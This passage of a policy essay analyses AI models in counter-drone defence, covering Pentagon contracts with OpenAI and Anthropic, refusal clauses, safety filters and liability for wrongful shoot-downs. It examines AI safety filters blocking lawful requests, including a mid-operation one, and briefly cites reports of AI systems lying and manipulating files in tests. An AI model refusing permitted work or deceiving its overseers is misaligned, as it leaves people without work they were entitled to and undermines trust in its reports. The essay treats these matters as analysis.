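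The base-rate sum helps show when each side of this argument is right. Suppose an operator reviews every alarm, rejects 90 per cent of the false ones and mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of the real ones. If two of 1,000 objects are hostile, the operator prevents about nine wrongful engagements and lets through an average of 0.1 hostile objects. If 900 are hostile, the same operator prevents about one wrongful engagement and lets through 45 hostile objects, not counting any that get through because review takes time. Human review is clearly worthwhile in the first case if a mistake could kill people. In the second, it would probably lead to more deaths than it prevented, unless the one harmless object it saved was something like an airliner.

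A defence that could switch quickly between the two arrangements would be better than one that always used either, but someone has to notice when the situation has changed. In Iraq, the Army prepared for a heavy missile attack and left its batteries in automatic mode, although it faced only nine missiles in 30 days.

Montgomery thinks crews will trust automation if it is predictable and they can see how it reaches its decisions. Hawley would add that trust must come from experience of specific situations, including ones where the system fails. On both views, rushing a new classifier into service looks unwise. Hawley complains that the military usually leaves serious testing with crews until a weapon is nearly finished, when there is little time or money to redesign it. Buying a counter-drone system in weeks could repeat this mistake much faster, though frequent software updates could make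 it easier to correct.

### Counter-drone weapons among civilian aircraft

In February 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, reportedly because a counter-drone laser was being used nearby. Closing the airspace protects airliners from the laser, but if every possible drone near a city leads to a closure, false alarms will disrupt civilian flights even when nobody fires the laser.

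*Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) points out that jamming a drone can also interfere with the radar, radio and satellite navigation of passing aircraft. Because this can endanger an airliner, an automatic jammer may need as much care near an airport as a gun does, even though it is exempt from the Pentagon's senior review.

On 9 November 2026 the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced an agreement on testing and using counter-drone systems in the United States. The FAA is to review proposed systems quickly, assess their risks to aircraft, and share technical data on anything unsafe. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio use, will also take part. Officials cited a surge in unauthorised drone flights over military bases and other sensitive places. An FBI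 official said the government was planning for worst cases, such as drones that carry explosives or chemical weapons or cause a stampede at a large event.

This review is the kind of earlier control that the Patriot batteries lacked in 2003, when nobody planned the return routes of friendly aircraft around the missiles. But the announcement lets the FAA recommend precautions and restrict airspace, and does not mention a power to veto a weapon. If the FAA thinks a system is unsafe and the military disagrees, the FAA's surest remedy may be to move aircraft out of the way, as it did at El Paso.

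Defense Secretary Hegseth said that operations on the southern border had shown that lasers and other new defences could work "rapidly and safely alongside civilian aviation." A period without an accident is weak support for this. If a system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake with each use, there would still be about a 90 per cent chance of no serious mistakes in 100 uses. Figures on how often the system flagged harmless aircraft would be much more informative, because false alarms are far more common than accidents.

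A Pentagon spokesperson would not tell Vincent what had prompted the agreement. The agencies did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check whether it requires live flight information to reach the weapon's operator. In Tehran, the military had cleared the airliner for take-off, but the operator who shot it down apparently did not know.

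## What the contracts' limits on autonomous weapons allow

The five departments kept the text of their counter-drone agreement private, and most of the AI developers' defence contracts are just as hard to inspect. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the clearest view of one, quoting two paragraphs of the contract the company had reached the day before. One of those paragraphs covers weapons, and it permits much more than the company's summary suggests.

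### OpenAI's clause and a base under attack

The paragraph lets the Department of Defense use the model "for all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also cites Directive 3000.09's requirement for rigorous testing before deployment.

The ban therefore applies only where some other rule already requires human control. Suppose an airbase sets its guns to fire automatically at an incoming drone swarm, while an operator watches and can stop them. OpenAI's model classifies radar tracks as hostile or not and issues the command to fire. A language model is a poor choice for this job, but the example is useful for testing what the contract allows.

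The laws of war require commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians, but they do not require a person to approve each shot. Aviation and radio regulations restrict where and when the base may shoot or jam, but not who picks the target. A commander can meet the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" by deciding to switch the guns on. The clause therefore forbids nothing at the base, because either that decision counts as human control, which the base already has, or the directive doesn't require human control here.

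The commander could set a stricter rule. In the Schneider interview, Horowitz points out that the directive governs how the department develops and fields weapons, while separate guidance on the use of force governs what people must decide in battle. Rules of engagement for a base beside an airport might require approval of every shot. If those rules count as "Department policy", automatic fire would breach both the contract and the orders. But whoever wrote the rules could drop that requirement at any time, and the contract would then no longer impose it either.

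If nobody is watching the guns, the base loses the directive's exemption for supervised defences and needs approval from senior officials. If they approve, the clause probably permits the arrangement. If they refuse, firing would violate the directive whether or not OpenAI had a contract. The clause would also make it a breach of contract, which would give OpenAI grounds to end the contract.

In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), Jeremy Howard and Luke Versweyveld similarly argue that the exception cancels out the ban, so the sentence adds no significant constraint to "all lawful purposes". They quote Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, endorsing an OpenAI employee's description of the extra wording as "window dressing".

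OpenAI's public red line has none of these conditions: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." Read literally, that rules out the supervised base defence, because the directive classes it as an autonomous weapon. In September 2026 a company spokesperson repeated this unconditional version to The Intercept and said that the signed agreement reflected it, but the published clause does not. An unpublished part of the contract might contain an unconditional ban, but OpenAI had good reason to publish its strongest wording. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, told a critic, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you", according to The Intercept (2026). When OpenAI announced amendments on 2 March after a public backlash, the new wording it published concerned surveillance, not weapons.

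Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, asks why the department would accept from OpenAI the restrictions it had just rejected from Anthropic. The clause suggests that, on weapons, the department agreed to rules it already had.

### Anthropic's line and its exceptions

Anthropic wanted a limit that did not depend on the department's rules. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. Amodei wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected to using them now because current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them and nobody had yet built the oversight they would need.

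In remarks that WBUR (2026) broadcast, Amodei said that AI models have "a basic unpredictability" that engineers have not solved. He also worried that a large army of drones would have no soldiers deciding whom to shoot. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

Horowitz found this position reasonable but complained that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" means. The supervised base defence, for example, selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can stop it. Because it does not take humans out of the loop entirely, it probably never crossed Anthropic's limit.

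Anthropic's exceptions matter more for defences that nobody supervises. The company has said publicly that all the contract language it proposed would have allowed "missile defense and similar uses". Emil Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic's team also agreed to a drone-swarm exception for his example of a laser defending a base while its troops sleep. Michael was complaining about the company at the time, so he had little reason to invent a concession.

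The table compares the positions, assuming that each use is lawful, has passed the required tests and has any approval it needs from senior officials.

| Use of the model | OpenAI's published clause | OpenAI's stated red line | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting tracks for a crew that approves every shot | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Automatic fire at drones while an operator watches | Allowed | Forbidden, read literally | Probably allowed |
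| Automatic fire at a swarm with nobody watching | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Reportedly allowed as an exception |
| Unsupervised drones that search for people and attack them | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden for now |

For base defence, OpenAI's public promise is stricter than what Anthropic offered. But for weapons that hunt people, which draw most of the moral objection, OpenAI's published contract wording is looser than Anthropic's position.

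### The missile question

The two sides disagree about what Amodei said when Michael asked him about a missile attack. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) first reported the exchange. In that account, Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help because of its ban on autonomous weapons if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence, and a spokesman called the other account "patently false".

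A defence official gave a slightly different account in a Washington Post article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. In this account the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile, and the official characterised Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out." Michael told Pirate Wires that he had described a hypersonic barrage with 90 seconds to respond. He recalled Anthropic's team saying that this might be an exception, "but just call me every time something happens". He said 20 people in the room could confirm it.

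The accounts may differ less than they seem to. Anthropic could have offered to exempt missile defence and also suggested a call about unforeseen cases, and Michael could have thought the call applied to missile defence too. Either way, according to Albergotti, Amodei told Hegseth on 24 February that Claude could automate missile defence, so by then the Pentagon had no reason to think that Anthropic would refuse to help stop a missile.

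Whoever is right about the meeting, Michael also has a broader objection. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* quotes him saying on a podcast, "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for. Another official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Peter Asaro, who campaigns against autonomous weapons, gave Scientific American two readings of a similar complaint that the restrictions left too much grey area. He said it could mean, generously, that AI has made surveillance very hard to define or, pessimistically, that officials want the forbidden uses but don't want to say so.

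A contract can make an exception for a whole category of uses, as Anthropic's wording about missile defence apparently did. Michael is right that nobody can list every future battle, but such an exception doesn't require a list. The Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised weapons that defend against time-critical or saturation attacks, without listing the attacks. A contract could have copied that exemption and extended it to unsupervised lasers over closed airspace.

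The parties would still have had to agree on who decides whether a new case fits the category. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, considers this the main difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans that it could enforce, while OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies that the government interprets.

The same issue arose when the department offered to promise human oversight and the ability to switch the AI off "as appropriate", according to the blogger thezvi in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. Anthropic's lawyers thought this wording would let the department decide that oversight was not appropriate. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic's killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon* cites a source familiar with the talks who said that Hegseth's team agreed on the last day to remove such wording. The deal then collapsed over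 analysing bulk data about Americans. If the source is right, the two sides may have been close to settling the weapons dispute when the talks ended.

### "Any lawful use"

The demand that Anthropic refused came from an AI strategy memo to the department's senior leaders, which Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July, and wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

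There are good practical reasons for a standard term. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic's earlier contract had 25 pages of restrictions, including one on planning strikes with missiles or bombs. A planning tool that cannot be used to plan attacks is unsuitable for an armed force. If four suppliers each set their own restrictions, a headquarters that combined their models would have to follow all four sets.

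But "lawful" sets no standard of reliability. A model that mistakes one light aircraft in 50 for a drone may be legal to use for many purposes and still be unfit to aim a gun. The department relies on testing to catch such problems, but Hegseth's memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. He also wants new models in use within 30 days of public release, and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

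The memo also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is a policy rather than a statute, but it has its own waiver procedure and the memo does not mention the directive, so it is unclear whether the board could waive it. This matters for OpenAI because its clause would weaken if the policies behind it were waived.

The approach may spread beyond the military. Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing government requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies.

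### The disputed refusal clause

A supplier could accept "any lawful use" in a contract and still deliver a model that refuses some requests. The department apparently wanted to prevent this. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates".

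OpenAI says it never agreed to this wording. Its spokesperson said that the document was an early draft from the department, that OpenAI rejected the phrase, and that the final contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no "active" contract with the company. His denial is narrower than OpenAI's because it would be true even if an earlier version had contained the phrase.

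The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was labelled a draft. A separate paper, signed by both parties, indicates that OpenAI agreed on 6 February to an expanded contract with the same version number, P00003. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document with the refusal wording was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation, and days later said the document was not the final version. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the papers and the lawyer's statements came from the government.

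Either a clerical mistake or an embarrassing clause that the parties later removed would explain all of this. The contract of 27 February has a section under the same heading, but the government has blacked out its entire text. Releasing that section would largely settle which explanation is correct.

A low refusal rate is not sinister in itself, because which requests a model refuses matters more than how many. The public version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. That is a sensible response to a stranger, but a targeting officer would need an answer, so a military version has to refuse less. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards". That is possible, but the phrase could also describe a model that does ordinary military work and still refuses a few forbidden tasks.

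### Enforcing a limit

Even a clear limit needs a remedy in case the government breaks it. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard contract rules. Tillipman explains that a supplier under those rules that thinks the government has broken the terms must usually keep performing the contract and make its claim later, generally for money.

The AI agreements seem to fall outside that rulebook. Anthropic's 2025 award was an "other transaction", a flexible agreement the department uses for prototypes. OpenAI did not announce what type of agreement it had signed, but The Intercept's papers show an amendment to OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal, so it is probably an other transaction too. The standard law on contract disputes does not cover other transactions, so the supplier has only the dispute procedure it negotiated. OpenAI has not published one.

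Suppose a base uses the model in July in a way that OpenAI considers a breach. The company first has to find out, which may be difficult with classified work. If it learns of the use in September and complains, the department can reply that its lawyers consider the use lawful. The two sides may then argue for months about an engagement that lasted about a minute. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract over a breach, but that would affect only future uses.

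Terminating a contract may not work quickly either. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would have used government powers to keep the model until it had a replacement. The threat to leave can still help discourage a lasting policy, because replacing a model is expensive and a public departure is embarrassing, but it is less effective at preventing a single misuse.

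A developer has even less power when an integrator supplies its model. If Anduril built an OpenAI model into Lattice, the government's contract would be with Anduril, which would have a separate contract with OpenAI. A limit in OpenAI's own agreement with the department would not automatically apply to that product. The developer might have to complain to the integrator, which would risk losing its largest customer if it took the developer's side. OpenAI's counter-drone partnership with Anduril dates from December 2024, 14 months before OpenAI published its red lines for classified work. Neither company has said whether those red lines apply to the partnership.

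### Freezing a policy at one date

OpenAI says the government cannot weaken the limits in its contract by changing the rules, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". This began to matter in practice in June 2026, when President Trump ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09.

Howard and Versweyveld think OpenAI is wrong about the words "applicable law", because courts normally read them as the law at the time someone acts. Mulligan wrote that the company intended them to mean the law on the day of signing. Howard and Versweyveld's closest precedent is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). Regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished the treatment. The contracts required the banks to obey "applicable" statutes, and the Supreme Court read this as including future ones.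 Howard and Versweyveld also cite a 1911 case in which a couple lost their lifetime railway passes because Congress had since banned free travel.

These cases are good evidence of how a court would read the phrase, but weaker support for Howard and Versweyveld's further argument that the government could not bind itself to an old rule even with a clear contract term. In the railway case, a new law forbade what the contract had promised, whereas OpenAI would face a new policy that permits more than the old one. The department could keep to the old limit without breaking any law. And in *Winstar* the government was liable for breaking its promise, although the new statute remained in force.

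A clause freezing the policy might therefore work if the parties wrote one, but the published text contains none. Investment treaties and similar agreements sometimes use "freezing clauses", which state that only the law as it stood on a given date applies. Howard and Versweyveld consulted experts who could not recall seeing one in American government procurement. The date in OpenAI's contract, 25 January 2023, appears only in the sentence about testing, not in the one about human control.

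Even a fully effective freeze would change little at the base in the example, because the 2023 directive it would preserve already allows supervised automatic fire.

### Limits in the technology

OpenAI puts more weight on technical limits. It runs the model only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. It keeps control of its safety stack (the refusal training, filters and monitoring around the model). It also sends engineers and safety researchers with security clearances to work with the government.

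Unlike a contract, these measures can stop a forbidden use before it happens. Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection OpenAI has. The staff are harder to assess. OpenAI describes them as "in the loop", but does not suggest that they approve engagements, as a human in the loop usually would. An engineer who helps install a system may notice a worrying plan, but will probably not be watching when a drone swarm arrives.

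OpenAI said this arrangement was stronger than those of other developers, which it said had relied mainly on usage policies. Thezvi disputes this, reporting that Anthropic's military model also had built-in refusals, filters and engineers on site. He adds that those engineers could monitor queries, which is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot see what military users type. Lin's finding deserves more weight because it rests on court evidence.

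The argument for limiting models to the cloud is Horowitz's point about lost data links. He says a cloud-only model "almost by definition" cannot power an autonomous weapon. Anthropic rejected a similar proposal during its talks. The Atlantic's source said the company saw the boundary between the cloud and the battlefield as "less a wall and more of a gradient", because networks can connect drones to distant data centres and commanders will want the strongest models available. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet that relayed the article, quotes the source's view that a model in Virginia making battlefield decisions is ethically little different from one at the front.

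For base defence, Anthropic has the better argument. An airbase in the Persian Gulf is about 11,000 kilometres from Virginia. A signal in optical fibre travels roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip takes at least 0.11 seconds. A drone flying at 50 metres a second moves less than 6 metres in that time. If the model then takes five seconds to respond, the drone moves another 250 metres. That is too slow for aiming a gun but fast enough for selecting which track the gun's computer should attack, so the cloud rule does not keep the model out of a fixed defence.

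Fire control on the base's own computers falls outside all three technical limits. The software there would be Anduril's or another contractor's, and OpenAI's filters can check only requests that reach OpenAI's model. The model could still influence the shooting by writing part of the fire-control code, labelling the images that train a drone classifier, or proposing how much each building on the base is worth defending. The filters would then be checking a programming or planning request, perhaps months before anyone fired. OpenAI's open-weight models, such as the one reportedly chosen for the drone-swarm contest, can run entirely outside the cloud.

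### When a filter blocks a lawful order

A safety stack can also block requests it should allow. Suppose OpenAI's filter wrongly blocks one lawful military request in 200, and a base sends a separate request for each of 20 drones. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one request being blocked would be about 10 per cent. In practice the requests would be almost identical, so the filter would tend to pass them all or block them all. The base would then face a smaller risk, perhaps 1 in 200, of losing the model's help against the entire swarm.

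The crew would have no time to appeal, and one operator could not approve shots at all 20 drones one by one. A base that depended on the model would have to switch immediately to ordinary fire-control software, and its crew would need to have practised the switch.

The published contract does not settle who is in the right when the model refuses a lawful request. It lets the department use the model for all lawful purposes, but gives OpenAI "full discretion" over a safety stack that can refuse requests. Tillipman asks which provision prevails, and thinks Hegseth's demand for models free from usage constraints indicates the department's answer. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks cared about the contract's wording partly because they believed an "all lawful use" clause would make it illegal to build in refusals of lawful requests. If that belief is correct, OpenAI's contract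 weakens the technical limits that the company cites as protection.

Altman has not claimed a right to overrule commanders, and he told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped the government would want the best models "even if our safety stack annoys them". Keeping the safety stack would then depend on OpenAI's models staying ahead of its competitors'.

Michael told Pirate Wires he feared that Anthropic might "put a guardrail in to prevent an operation from happening". Lin found that Anthropic could not do this to a model it had already delivered. But OpenAI says it can run and update its filters while the military uses the model. Tillipman suggests that the department preferred OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk of a supplier disabling the system mid-operation. The legal wording may remove that risk, but the technical arrangement, as OpenAI describes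 it, gives the company more ability to interfere than Anthropic had.

The parties could reduce the danger by testing the filter against realistic air defence requests before deployment, keeping its settings unchanged during operations, and making sure that no weapon depends on the model's output to fire. For a system with only seconds to respond, the last measure is the most important.

### Who should set the limits

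Hegseth's strongest argument is that voters can remove a president who uses weapons badly but cannot remove Amodei. Khlaaf, who is not an ally of the Pentagon, also told The Intercept that private companies should not make decisions in warfare that are a state's responsibility.

This argument shows that the government decides what the military does, but not that a particular company must help. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, told The Washington Post that the solution was "to cancel the contract". Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic* likewise recommends switching to another provider. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* adds that a supplier has no duty to act against its conscience beyond what the law requires.

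A supplier has the strongest case for a limit when the limit concerns its own product. A missile manufacturer can warn against firing its missile below a certain temperature without trying to command the army, and an AI developer may likewise know about faults that a customer's tests would miss. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that AI systems have lied and manipulated files in tests, and compares a scheming model to an insider threat, so a military has its own reasons to want such warnings.

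But a limit based on reliability should include a test for when it ends. Amodei's February statement gave no error rate that he would consider good enough, and models have improved considerably since then. A better clause would set a measurable standard, such as how many harmless aircraft the system may mistake for drones, and would expire once independent testers confirmed that a model had met it.

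Amodei's other concern, about armies of drones without soldiers who exercise judgement, is a political question. Legislators should decide it, but they mostly have not. According to a University of Oxford commentary, OpenAI and the department negotiated their safeguards quickly, in private and without congressional oversight. The European Union's AI Act excludes defence entirely (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Hegseth's memo is not a law, and a later secretary could withdraw it. Anyone who thinks elected representatives should set these limits has a reason to want a statute, as Tillipman does, and not just a contract that leaves everything to the department.

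Until there is one, a supplier should be free to decline uses it cannot safely support, as long as it does so before delivery. The government can then buy elsewhere. Altman expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." Having another willing supplier makes one company's refusal less dangerous for the military, but it also means the refusal protects other people less.

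Once soldiers depend on a system, its supplier should have much less freedom to change or withdraw it. Amodei accepted this when he offered to keep Claude available during a transition. A written exclusion gives commanders time to find another tool, which they would not have if the supplier changed a filter during a battle.

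## Who answers for a wrongful shoot-down

A contract settles what a supplier and the government owe each other, but not whom a family should blame or sue if a relative dies in a mistaken engagement.

Questions about who is responsible usually mix four kinds of responsibility. Moral blame belongs to people who did wrong when they knew, or should have known, enough to do better. Criminal liability means a court can punish someone for a defined offence, usually after proof of intent, recklessness or negligence. Civil liability means having to pay compensation, which a company may owe for a defective product even if none of its staff were careless. State responsibility means a state whose forces break international law owes reparation to the state it wronged, even if no soldier committed a crime.

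A government can pay compensation for a wrongful shoot-down without punishing anyone, and a court-martial can convict a sergeant without compensating the victims' families.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines which learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, the argument runs as follows:

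1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot foresee or control its behaviour in detail, because that behaviour comes from training and experience instead of rules that somebody wrote.
3. When such a machine kills the wrong person, its makers and users are therefore not responsible.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because punishment would mean nothing to it.
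5. A state can fight justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths it causes.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such machines as weapons.

Matthias described the responsibility gap and left society to choose between accepting it and giving up the machines. The claim about just wars and the conclusion are Sparrow's. He compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commander to control them fully but are too young to be held responsible themselves.

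Sparrow had in mind machines that choose targets far more freely than any counter-drone system does now. His argument hardly applies to a Phalanx, which follows fixed rules. It applies better to a trained classifier, whose individual mistakes are hard to predict. But testers can measure how often the classifier mistakes a helicopter for a drone. A commander who knows that rate can foresee that the system will eventually fire at a helicopter, even without knowing which one.

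### Commanders and the people who field the weapon

Armed forces usually say that the commander is responsible. Under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, however, commanders are guilty only if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that the doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly, because a machine has no criminal intent and so commits no crime for the commander to prevent.

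Commanders are responsible for their own orders, even if the doctrine of command responsibility doesn't treat a gun as a subordinate. An officer who leaves a gun on automatic near a hospital, knowing that it confuses helicopters with drones, has done something wrong.

A broader reply is that whoever fields an unpredictable weapon risks other people's lives and should answer for the result. Under the common law, the owner of a tiger that escapes and mauls someone is likewise liable, however good the cage was. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof similarly argues in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even where no individual is guilty.

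Sparrow anticipated part of this reply. He accepted that a commander who fires artillery takes responsibility for the risk of a stray shell, but thought that blaming the commander becomes less fair as the weapon makes more of the choices. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller answer that whether a weapon distributes risk fairly matters more than whether every death has a culprit. Likewise, a bridge that meets a sound standard may still collapse in a freak storm, and there may be nobody who deserves blame.

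The view that whoever fields an air defence weapon should answer for it is convincing about compensation, but less so about blame. A state that benefits from automatic fire should compensate the people it hits by mistake. Whether anyone also deserves blame depends on what they knew and how hard they tried to find out. The argument that there is a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed, is strongest when nobody has measured the weapon's error rate, but then the people who fielded it can be blamed for not measuring it.

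### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, describes a different failure, in which the person blamed had little control over what happened. Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the operator's expense.

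One of Elish's examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while driving itself in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, so she bore some blame. Elish's point still holds, because an operator can be at fault and still carry much more of the blame than their share of control justifies.

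Air defence has a mixed record of holding people accountable for wrongful shoot-downs. In 1994 two American fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The only person to face a court-martial was Captain Jim Wang, who supervised controllers aboard a radar plane, and the court acquitted him. After Iran shot down flight 752 over Tehran, an Iranian military court gave the longest sentence in the case to the commander of the missile system. Many of the victims' families rejected the trial, partly because it did not include the senior officials who had left the airspace open.

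But after the Vincennes shot down flight 655, the Navy punished nobody, and Captain Rogers later received a medal for his service in command of the ship. Central Command also disciplined nobody after the Patriot shot down the Navy jet in 2003. In both cases the military treated the deaths as accidents of war, which kept the operators from becoming scapegoats but also meant that nobody higher up had to answer for them.

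### A medical helicopter near the base

Suppose an American airbase in an allied country faces drone attacks most nights. From dusk until dawn, its counter-drone system is set to fire automatically while an operator watches and can stop it. The integrator that supplied the system uses a frontier AI developer's image model to label what the cameras detect. During an attack by 20 drones, the model labels a hospital helicopter as another drone. The operator has seven seconds to stop the system and does nothing. The system shoots the helicopter down, killing the pilot, two medics and a patient.

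| | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The screen showed a hostile drone | Could have stopped the system, which would also have stopped it firing at the real drones |
| Commander | The hospital flew helicopters at night | Could have agreed a safe route with the hospital, or required approval for slow targets |
| Approving official | The tests had included no helicopters at night | Could have ordered more tests, or forbidden automatic fire until they were finished |
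| Integrator | The model had trouble with helicopters, and the hospital's flight plans did not reach the operator's screen | Could have connected the flight plans and warned the crews |
| AI developer | The model mistook 1 in 200 helicopters for drones when they flew towards the camera in the dark | Could have retrained the model, or made sure that its warning reached the military |

Three weeks earlier, another operator at the base had stopped the system when it selected a helicopter. That operator recorded the event in the shift log, but nobody passed it on.

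If two hospital flights a week approach the cameras in the dark, and the system fires whenever the model makes this mistake, it has about a 40 per cent chance of shooting one down within a year. The accident was foreseeable, but nobody calculated the risk because only the developer knew the error rate and only the commander knew how often the helicopters flew.

The operator is probably the least to blame, but is the easiest person to investigate. Military prosecutors could consider charges of dereliction of duty or negligent homicide. Under American military law, negligent homicide requires only simple negligence. But the operator would have a strong defence, since the screen was wrong and pressing the stop switch would have exposed the base to 20 drones. Even without a trial, the operator's career might end because of those seven seconds.

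The commander bears more responsibility, because they knew about the hospital and had weeks to arrange a safe route. A war-crimes charge would still be very unlikely to succeed, because the law generally punishes deliberate or reckless attacks on civilians, not honest mistakes. A reprimand or removal from command is more plausible.

The official who approved the system had even more time and faces less risk of punishment. The system is exempt from senior review because it is a supervised defence, so this official may be quite junior. Hegseth's November guidance would also have required any delay for further testing to be recorded as a "risk of inaction". Federal law protects officials from personal lawsuits over acts within the scope of their jobs. Unless the official hid something, the worst likely outcome is an uncomfortable hearing in Congress.

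The integrator decided what the operator would see. If it knowingly gave the military false information about the system's performance, the government could sue it for fraud under the False Claims Act, but the damages would go mainly to the government, not to the families. The integrator might also lose future contracts.

The AI developer can't argue that its model was too unpredictable for anyone to foresee the error, because it had measured the error. Sparrow argues that a designer who discloses a weapon's limits passes much of the responsibility to the user. The developer did warn its customer, the integrator, but the integrator did not pass the warning on. How much blame the developer deserves depends on whether it had good reason to think the integrator would do so, and whether it knew the integrator was selling an automatic weapon. If it did know, sending a technical note and asking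 nothing more was not enough.

All five therefore bear some moral responsibility, so there is no responsibility gap in that sense. But those who had the most time to prevent the accident are the hardest to hold to account.

### What happened after flight 655

In 1989 Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over flight 655. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court ruled. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the families of 248 Iranian victims. Families received $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. The rest settled other claims between the two countries. The American government expressed deep regret but did not accept legal liability.

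The settlement shows that a state can pay without anyone establishing fault. It took more than seven years and required a government willing to pursue the case. The helicopter's victims would also depend on their own government, which might not want a public quarrel with an ally that was defending it.

Some of the families had meanwhile sued in American courts, accusing the government of negligence and companies that had helped build the Aegis system of defective design. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected both sets of claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

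The United States won because Congress has preserved the government's immunity from claims arising from the armed forces' "combatant activities" in "time of war". The court held that no formal declaration of war was needed and that the fighting in the Persian Gulf qualified. It added that the immunity applies whether the military chooses its targets wisely or foolishly. The companies won because the judges thought Congress wanted no one to owe a duty of care to people American forces fire on in combat. Allowing a claim against the weapon's makers would have created such a duty indirectly.

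That reasoning is persuasive for a captain under attack, who should not have to think about lawsuits. It is much weaker for engineers designing a display in peacetime, who have time to be careful. Fear of a lawsuit might have encouraged them to put the aircraft's altitude on the large screens. But a jury would have had difficulty separating the display's design from the crew's decisions in battle, and much of the evidence would have been secret.

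### Whether the shields cover a model developer

Military contractors have two main shields. The Supreme Court created the government contractor defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine who drowned after a helicopter crash. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

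- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met those specifications.
- The contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

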